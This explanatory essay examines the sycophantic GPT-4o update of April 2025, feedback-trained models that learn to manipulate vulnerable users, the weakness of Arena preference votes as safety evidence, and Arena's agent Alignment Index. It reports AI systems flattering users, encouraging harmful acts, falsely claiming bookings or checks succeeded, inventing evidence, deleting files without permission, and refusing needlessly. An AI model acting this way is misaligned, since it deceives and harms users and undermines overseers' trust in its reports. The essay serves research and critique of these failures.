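On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear even when that was inaccurate or against their interests. It flattered them, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

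OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, dated May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, fresher data, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

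The company called this an early assessment. Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs reward, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came from that reward alone.

Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before launch also said this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

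The *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had prepared many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users liked the answers from the winner, known internally as HH, best and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively.

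The reporters' account and OpenAI's differ on one point. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, people whose job was to judge the model's behavior noticed something wrong before the release, but OpenAI gave more weight to user approval.

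The return figures also give reason to doubt OpenAI's first proposed remedy, which was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If the company measures satisfaction by whether people come back, HH would have passed by that measure too, at least over the length of the A/B test. To measure it better, the company would have to find out whether the advice helped, for example by asking people weeks later how a decision turned out.

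By Sunday, April 27, soon after the model's release, OpenAI had decided that the behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. But the restored version, from late March, was one of the updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just called too "sycophant-y". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back any further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

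OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The new blocking rule matters most, because in April the testers' unease was not formal grounds for stopping the launch. OpenAI still decides when a tester's impression is serious enough to override good A/B results.

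### Why people approve of bad advice

People rate an answer more highly when it takes their side in a quarrel, according to experiments that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They may still laugh at praise for a soggy cereal cafe, and OpenAI's most vocal users objected as soon as the update was public. But those reactions don't mean that OpenAI's A/B test, which had a small number of users, missed a general dislike of sycophancy.

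The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of actions in a set that included lying, forging a signature and harming others. Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users 49% more often than people did, which appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio.

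They then randomly assigned 2,405 people to receive either a sycophantic answer or one that disapproved of the user's behavior. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who got the sycophantic version with those who got the disapproving one.

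| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, answer labeled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants still rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the source more and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. A thumbs-up button would record this approval at the end of the chat, before the user sees the consequences of not apologizing.

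The effect on behavior is less certain than the effect on ratings, because the researchers mostly measured what people said they would do. They also asked participants to write a letter to the other person in the conflict, which is closer to real behavior, although nobody had to send it. Of those who had received the disapproving answer, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

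The study also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. In the live chats, the researchers could not know who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The first two experiments did not have that problem and showed larger effects.

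### How the average hides a small group

A product can get a better average rating while harming some of its users. Suppose a company tests a new chatbot on 100,000 people, and 2% of them will approve of an answer that encourages something dangerous. If the new version gives those 2,000 people such answers and treats everyone else as before, their approval can raise the average.

| Users | Number | Approval of old version | Approval of new version |
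|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 98,000 | 70% | 70% |
| Users who welcome harmful encouragement | 2,000 | 70% | 95% |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 70% | 70.5% |

The company sees approval rise by half a point, and the whole gain comes from the people it is harming. If it uses approval as a reward, training will reinforce the harmful behavior.

The average can also rise when the harmed users complain, because they may be a small share of all users. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal intent in a given week, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused these conditions, but they illustrate how a vulnerable group can be a small share of users and still include many people. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million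 people.

If approval in a group of that size fell from 70% to zero, the overall rate would drop by only about 0.1 percentage points. A rise of half a point among everyone else would more than offset the drop. Even without that rise, the company would need about 1.5 million independent ratings of each version to distinguish the drop from chance. A test on 10,000 people would include about 15 members of the group. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab, who worked with OpenAI to study emotional use of ChatGPT, likewise warned that its effects may not be noticeable in platform-wide averages.

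Companies can look at groups separately only if they know which groups to look for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

### Training a model on thumbs

A model trained on user approval can learn by itself which users are vulnerable. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

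They used about 128,000 starting prompts in four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking chats, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to tell them falsely that the booking had succeeded.
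- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political chats, the model learned to agree with users' views, however extreme.

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared when the researchers trained several sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters.

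In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, so the results are unsurprising. The researchers therefore changed the therapy-like chats so that only some users rewarded it, and gave those users background descriptions implying they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else normal advice. The descriptions didn't need to portray them as gullible for this to happen, because the model could learn from other differences between the groups.

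Williams and colleagues built approval of harmful answers into their simulated users, so they can't show how many real people would approve of such answers. But the result of the 2% experiment requires only a small minority to approve, and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues make that easy to believe. It is less certain that real users would reveal their vulnerability as clearly as the simulated ones did. It is also less certain that thumbs-up ratings would be the main influence on a real product's training, since companies combine them with other rewards. Paid raters are also easy to mislead, but they usually reveal nothing about themselves to the model, whereas a user's conversation gives it information it can use to adapt to that person.

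The researchers tried mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy-like chats. They also had another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking chats the model went from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded to a subtler behavior. It tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

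Standard tests missed much of this. After training on feedback, the models often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% experiment the scores didn't change at all. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't fix the behavior in the therapy-like chats. The tests used general prompts without the cues that triggered the harmful answers. A sycophancy test like the one OpenAI promised would have the same weakness unless it included conversations like those of vulnerable users.

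### Competing for an audience

A company may also train a model to win customers or votes for someone else. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two versions of each message. The researchers trained the models on whichever version the majority preferred. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

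After training, the models beat their untrained versions more often than not, with win rates of up to 57.5%. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other problems, which increased in nine of ten comparisons even though the researchers had instructed the models to remain truthful. One model, for example, began to describe a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

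El and Zou found that the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 188.6%. In the same task and with the same training method, Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though its win rate improved. More success with an audience therefore doesn't always come with more disinformation.

The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods. For Llama, the method that raised sales by 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The method with the 14.0% rise raised sales by 5.9 points. For Qwen, misrepresentation rose by 40% or more while sales barely improved, so some of the change may be a side effect of further training rather than a result of selling more.

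The experiment still supports the general concern, since most of the harms rose without anyone asking for them. The researchers also showed real people pairs of Llama's pitches, one from before training and one from after. The participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so a simulated audience can teach a model to persuade real buyers. The human test didn't measure whether the misleading pitches were the ones that persuaded participants.

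### Engagement goals in reporting and in court

Usage data, as well as clicks, influenced ChatGPT. OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial inside the company at the time. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success.

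Engagement remained a target after the withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can attract users with better answers, but a growth target also gives staff a reason to treat complaints about coldness as a problem to solve, whether or not the colder answers were better for the people complaining.

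The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims of defective design and failure to warn. They allege that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement, according to a press summary, *News Alert* (2025). OpenAI responded that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and gave the court the transcripts under seal.

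Another complaint, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), concerns the suicide of Alice Carrier and alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic to keep users hooked. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. PPC Land reports that the Florida complaint cites OpenAI's April 2025 statement about GPT-4o's overly supportive answers as evidence.

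These allegations go further than the published evidence. OpenAI's two accounts support the claim that user feedback helped make GPT-4o more sycophantic, and the employees' accounts support the claim that return rates influenced the release. Neither shows that the company wanted a sycophantic model. Internal documents could settle the question, and state officials have begun to demand them. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that New York's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about how it maintains engagement, as part of a multistate investigation that also covers sycophancy. OpenAI said it would respond "constructively", according to PBS News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

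In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies asking for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

### The case for user feedback

Companies have good reasons to keep using this feedback. It costs almost nothing, whereas paid raters are slow and expensive. Like voting on Arena, it also covers uses nobody planned for. OpenAI admitted in its second account that it had not realized how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Users' complaints also exposed the problem with the April update within days, after the company's prepared tests had missed it.

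OpenAI argues that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That suggests using negative feedback to find faults without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. Chai's results offer some support. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three of four stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, compared with 1.2% for one that predicted the full four stars. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than seeking perfect ones, though conversation length is a doubtful measure of success. Negative feedback can also mislead, as when the simulated users in the booking chats gave the model a thumbs-down for honestly reporting an error.

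The company makes a similar argument for return rates. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people returning to ChatGPT "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is probably right for someone who uses it to fix spreadsheets, but less convincing for someone who comes back every night because the chatbot agrees with them. In the joint study by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more. Either way, the heaviest use came disproportionately from people who were doing badly, so a company can't treat heavy use as a sign that users are doing well.

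Another argument is that users should decide for themselves. OpenAI now lets them choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly", so someone who wants a warm tone can have one without imposing it on everyone else. But this choice doesn't protect people who choose flattery because they mistake it for good judgment. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair".

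### Whether sycophancy has fallen

The most sycophantic version of ChatGPT is no longer available, and OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o altogether on February 13, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users, or about 100,000 people, chose it each day. Many of them protested that its replacement, GPT-5.2, was colder.

Their complaints are weak evidence that sycophancy has fallen, because a model can be cold and still agree with everything. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers distorted people's judgment about equally whether the wording was warm or neutral. Better evidence comes from October 2025, when psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5, released that August, with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. That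 is an improvement in handling crises, which are a small part of what people ask about.

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published high rates of agreement for everyday advice, but the models they tested include older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rates are better evidence of the problem than of a trend. PPC Land cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, published in November 2025, which found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio doesn't measure sycophancy, since "yes" is often the right answer. To measure a trend, researchers could give each new model the 2,000 Reddit posts, plus new ones it can't have seen in training, and report how often it sides with someone others judged to be wrong.

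## Whether preference votes can register safety failures

OpenAI's users liked the version of GPT-4o that the company soon withdrew for sycophancy, so approval can hide at least one kind of harm. Votes might still reveal others. A safety property is a fact about a model's behavior that bears on harm, such as whether it deceives people, exceeds its permissions or helps with dangerous requests. A failure of this kind lowers a model's Arena score only if it meets four conditions:

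- The failure shows in the answer that the voter sees.
- The voter recognizes it.
- The voter minds it enough to prefer the other answer.
- It happens often enough to move the score.

A safety failure affects a model's score only if some voters notice it and mind it.

### An insecure program that runs

Suppose a user of Arena's web development ranking asks two models for a customer login page. Both pages work, but one page's code puts whatever a visitor types straight into its database query. An attacker could type a command instead of a name and read every customer's record. The user tries both pages and votes for the one that looks and works better. The user would have to read the code or attack the page to find the flaw.

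The closest experiment tested whether people could spot incorrect programs, not insecure ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten students with Python experience up to ten minutes to decide whether a small AI model's program solved a given problem. The students could run the program and write their own tests, and they earned more for correct judgments. Students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers based the model's training reward on only the two simplest tests for each problem. The students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs the model wrote before this training and 47.9% of those it wrote afterward. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote.

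The trained model's programs were also harder to read, but this may be a side effect of the setup. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short. The model also had to fit each program into 384 tokens, which may have taught it to write dense code. Whatever the cause, paid students with ten minutes and a way to run the code still accepted nearly half of the incorrect programs. Arena's voters have less reason to look closely, and a security flaw is harder to find than a wrong result because the program still does what the user asked.

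Some failures rarely appear in a battle. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools or users who kept pushing over several turns. An AI judge scored each model's behavior from 1 to 5. On strategic deception and on sabotage during long tasks, the best and worst models were more than 3.6 points apart. Most battles are short, so a model that deceives people only under sustained pressure would seldom deceive a voter.

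### A confident false medical claim

A model might tell someone who takes a blood thinner that ibuprofen is safe for a headache, when the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The error is visible in the response, but most people who ask the question don't know the answer, and raters in a study by Hosking and colleagues missed most errors in assertive answers.

Clinicians are better placed to notice safety failures in medical answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between two models' answers to medical questions and rate each answer for harmlessness and accuracy. In 46% of about 5,160 votes, the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

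That conclusion underrates the individual votes. The 46% includes 42% in which clinicians gave both answers the same harmlessness rating, so neither was the safer choice. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time (a ratio of 54 to 4). The same calculation gives 97% for accuracy. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the same person voted and rated, and someone who likes an answer may rate it generously on everything.

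The clinicians' favorite model, GPT-OSS 120B, got a failing mark in 18% of its harmlessness ratings, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place. The models did not all answer the same questions, so harder cases may explain some of this difference. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and failure rates, but the rates it lists for 12 models give a correlation close to zero. Length, clarity and completeness also predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. Clinicians can usually tell which of two answers is safer, but a model can still rank high by winning their votes on other grounds.

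Voters without medical training are more like the readers in the other experiment by Wen and colleagues. For each question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 readers had three minutes to judge each answer against the passage. In one version, the researchers trained the model on a reward learned from Arena votes. Readers then approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy barely improved. They approved 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%. The model had become better at inventing evidence, including quotations and statistics.

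Chandna and colleagues found serious faults in this training. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right. The model being trained received only the opening, which lacked the information needed for the answer in 86% to 88% of cases, so it had little chance of learning to be correct but could still learn to persuade. When they supplied the full passage and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They reran only the version based on Arena votes and did not repeat the study with human readers.

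The original experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead, but it is better evidence of how often readers miss errors. Its readers had the source text and were paid more for correct judgments, yet they approved nearly half of the wrong answers even before the training. Arena's voters have the advantage of seeing two answers, which gives them a reason to check when the answers contradict each other, but not when both models make the same mistake.

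A model can also lose votes by admitting that it doesn't have an answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale. A user could therefore be more satisfied with an invented drug dose than with an admission that the model doesn't have the answer.

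### Help with a fraud that the voter wants

Suppose a voter asks two models for a message from a made-up landlord, to collect deposits on an apartment that doesn't exist. One model writes it and the other declines. The voter understands the difference but wanted the message. The people who would lose their deposits have no vote, so the model that failed on safety is likely to win.

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) measured how refusals do on Arena. Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier that was right 88% of the time, and applied it to 49,938 single-prompt battles. The last row of the table covers ethical refusals of prompts that an automatic filter had flagged for illegal activity.

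| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Refusal for lack of ability or information | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal, prompt flagged for illegal activity | 15% | 34% | 51% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. Refusals of requests flagged for illegal activity did better, but still lost more than twice as often as they won. Pasch gives no separate figure for fraud. Both models probably refused in many of the ties.

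Ethical refusals have a modest effect on a model's score. They made up 2.7% of the answers. After accounting for the models involved and the length of the answers, Pasch estimated that refusing lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. A model that refused as often as the average could gain roughly 6 Arena points by answering everything. That would move it up several places among the current leaders, and it would also make the model more willing to help with fraud. But the votes date from when versions of GPT-4 led the ranking, and newer models may refuse less often or more tactfully.

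Pasch's comparison can't fully separate the effect of a refusal from that of the prompt that led to it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, separated the two more cleanly using logs of real conversations. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after each. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and data set with precise enough estimates, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. The other six showed no clear effect.

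Engagement metrics can have the same problem as votes. When a model refuses to help someone plan a fraud and that person gives up and leaves, the refusal has worked, but the departure lowers measures of continued use.

People's opinion of a refusal may also depend very little on why the user asked. In the experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the model responded explained 22% of the variation in participants' views of what the model should do, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

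### A rare but severe failure

Even if every voter notices a failure and votes against it, the failure may be too rare to affect the ranking. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one fails badly in a share f of its battles and always loses the vote when it does. It wins half of the remaining battles, so its win rate is:

(1 − f) / 2

If a model fails in 1 of 100 battles, loses that one, and wins half of the rest, it wins 49.5% overall. On the Arena scale, this changes its score by 400 × log₁₀(0.495 / 0.505), or about −3.5 points. The last column of the table gives the number of votes, ignoring ties, that the model would need for its 95% margin of error to be as small as this drop.

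| Battles with a failure | Win rate | Change in score | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45% | −35 | about 400 |
| 1 in 100 | 49.5% | −3.5 | about 38,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.95% | −0.35 | about 3.8 million |

A safety failure in 1 of 100 battles would lower a model's score by less than even Gemini 4 Argon's margin of error in Arena's mid-November ranking, which was 5 points either way. A failure in 1 of 1,000 would lower it by far less. Detecting the rarer failure would take 3.8 million votes on a single model, or about 40% of all the votes in Arena's text ranking.

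A score doesn't show why a model lost, so more votes would not solve the problem. A model that fails badly in 1 of 100 battles can make up the loss by winning 50.5% of the others instead of 50%, and slightly longer answers might be enough to do that.

A vote doesn't record how bad a failure was. A model loses one battle for giving instructions that could kill someone, the same as it would for writing a dull poem. In a product with a million conversations a day, a failure in 1 of every 1,000 would happen a thousand times a day, yet it would lower the model's Arena score by about a third of a point.

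In practice the loss is usually smaller still, because some voters miss the failure or don't mind it. For failures that are not too common, a good approximation is:

points lost ≈ 347 × f × r × m

Here r is the share of visible failures that voters recognize. The last factor, m, is the share of voters who recognize a failure and choose the other model because of it, minus the share who recognize it and choose the failing model because of it, both taken among voters who recognize the failure. If 5% of a model's answers contain a false medical claim, one voter in five notices, and all who notice choose the other model because of it, the loss is again 3.5 points. When most voters want the harmful help, as in the fraud example, m is negative and the failure raises the score.

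A targeted test is much more efficient because it doesn't need millions of votes. If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind, 3,000 such prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The testers do have to know what kind of prompt to try and be able to recognize the failure.

### What Arena scores follow instead

Researchers have sometimes treated Arena as a measure of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such measures capture anything that ordinary ability tests don't. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. Arena scores correlated at 0.62 with capability, and about as strongly with the amount of computing used to train the models. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with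 one another, so Arena behaved much like one more test of ability. A company could therefore present a rise in its Arena score as progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Those models are now old, but later checks gave similar results. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found that, across 13 models, Arena scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the average of eight skills. In *RSI Arena*, human ratings had the same correlation with progress on standard tests.

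Arena scores that correlate with capability may also correlate with safety, because more capable models often behave better too. Petrova and Burden combined their results into a general alignment score, which correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability across 19 models. If capability alone connects Arena scores with alignment, their correlation should be about 0.62 × 0.72, or 0.45. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and methods, but it means that a moderate correlation between Arena scores and a safety test would not show that voters notice safety failures. To test that, researchers would have to compare models of similar capability.

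Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 were nearly tied in Arena's general ranking in December 2025, but in Petrova and Burden's scenarios, Opus behaved well 89.9% of the time and Grok 66.7%. Opus 4.5 was also the judge, although the researchers found little sign that it favored Claude models. Each model's settings may also have differed between the two rankings. Even so, a buyer who looked only at the general ranking would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

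*RSI Arena* also tested what happens when developers train on votes. Ten AI agents each built a chat model, then received the records of its battles and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models improved relative to NVIDIA's own version in the ratings corrected for style. But one model's score for harmful help on StrongREJECT, a test with dangerous requests, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes may not have caused this rise, since the agents' instructions never mentioned safety and three of the models had given more harmful help than the untrained base model before any agent saw a vote.

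### The case for votes as safety evidence

Votes can correct a weakness in safety tests. A model can get a perfect score on a set of dangerous requests by refusing everything, including a parent's question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Needless refusal is a defect that can itself cause harm, and Kireyev cites several evaluations that treat it this way. Voters see a refusal at once and dislike it, and refusals are common enough to affect a score. In Pasch's data, the filter had not flagged 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Some of these prompts asked for harmless jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. The filter probably missed some dangerous requests, but many of the refusals were clearly excessive.

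Voters also don't treat all caution alike. Ethical refusals lost 55% of battles when the filter had not flagged the prompt, but 43% when it had. Answers that gave an ethical warning and then helped did about as well overall as ordinary answers, though they won only 27% of battles against ordinary answers. A developer can therefore often keep a sensible warning without losing many votes.

Users also vote against harm that they can see. A model that insulted people unprompted would lose many battles, as would one whose programs crashed. The clinicians' votes suggest that voters who know the subject can do the same for dangerous advice. The wide range of prompts on a live site is again an advantage for detecting such failures.

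The best argument for voting applies to questions of contested values, such as whether a model should write a dark joke about a funeral or a satire of a religion. No expert can settle these questions, and if the public has no say, a few employees of AI companies will decide them. Using AI judges instead of voters would favor refusal. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that AI judges rated ethical refusals significantly more favorably than users did. On these questions, a user's annoyance at a refusal is legitimate evidence of what the rule should be.

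That argument supports asking the public, but a vote on Arena is a poor way to do it. Arena's voters are not a cross-section of the public, and they choose between two particular answers, which may differ in many ways besides the disputed value. People's views on harm can also be unstable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. A company that wants to know what the public thinks of a rule would learn more by asking a balanced sample about the rule itself, by asking more than once, and by including people who might be harmed by the answers.

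### Which safety properties votes can carry

Votes can reflect needless refusals, unwanted hostility and visible tool failures if these occur in at least a few percent of battles. They can also reflect factual safety to some extent when the voters are qualified in the subject, as on the sites limited to clinicians. A sudden fall in a model's score could be an early warning of such problems, but someone would have to read the conversations to find the cause.

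Votes from the general public are an unreliable measure of errors that take expertise or time to notice, such as security flaws and plausible but false medical advice. They can't show how a model behaves over long tasks, under sustained pressure or with access to tools the voter doesn't see, and they can't rule out a severe failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations. When a user asks for help harming other people, votes tend to favor responses that provide it, since the voter is often the person who wanted the help.

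A model can therefore score high on Arena and still have serious failures of all these kinds, so a buyer who cares about them needs tests that target them. Arena's own safety rankings don't rely on preference votes.

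## Measuring safety on crowd platforms without preference votes

Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in steps, to tidy a folder of project files. The agent deletes a file it had no permission to touch and reports that everything is in order. The user sees a tidy folder and clicks "approve". That click counts in the agent's favor, but the site also has a log of the session, with the user's instructions, the delete command and the final report. Anyone who reads the log can see that the agent deleted a file without permission.

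Arena has used such logs to rank agents since June 2026 and to rank their safety since October. Counting failures directly takes far less data than detecting them through their effect on votes. The October ranking averages about 3,300 sessions per model. If a model fails in 2% of them, its true failure rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%.

### The Alignment Index

The sessions come from Agent Mode, where Arena's visitors give an agent whole tasks to complete. According to Arena's description of its method, visitors submitted 160,480 tasks in one week, most often writing code (17.5%) or looking things up (10.8%). Agents ran commands on a computer in 41% of sessions, so they had opportunities to do damage.

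Arena assigns a model to each session at random and compares each model's average outcome with the average across all models. It began with five measures. Three depended on users: their approve and disapprove clicks, their praise and complaints, and whether they accepted the agent's corrections. The other two counted technical faults, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist. None of the five measured whether the agent had permission for what it did or reported it truthfully. But Arena noticed in the logs that agents sometimes presented unfinished jobs as complete, which it called "bluffing".

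The Alignment Index, launched on October 8, 2026, measures this kind of behavior. Arena's changelog lists three failures: unauthorized actions, false attribution (naming the wrong source or cause for something) and deceptive completion (passing off unfinished work as done). The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even so, Arena found leading models deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they never ran.

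The order at the top is probably less certain than the improvement between generations. Arena added those three models to its agent ranking between September 24 and October 2, at most two weeks before the index came out, so they may have had fewer sessions than average. If a model had only 500 sessions, an observed failure rate of 2% would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 3.6%.

Random assignment keeps one model from getting careful programmers while another gets people playing around, but it balances users and tasks only among models that are on the site at the same time. If people brought easier jobs in September than in June, the newer models would look safer than they are. Still, outside reporting is consistent with the index. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, described a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models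 are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

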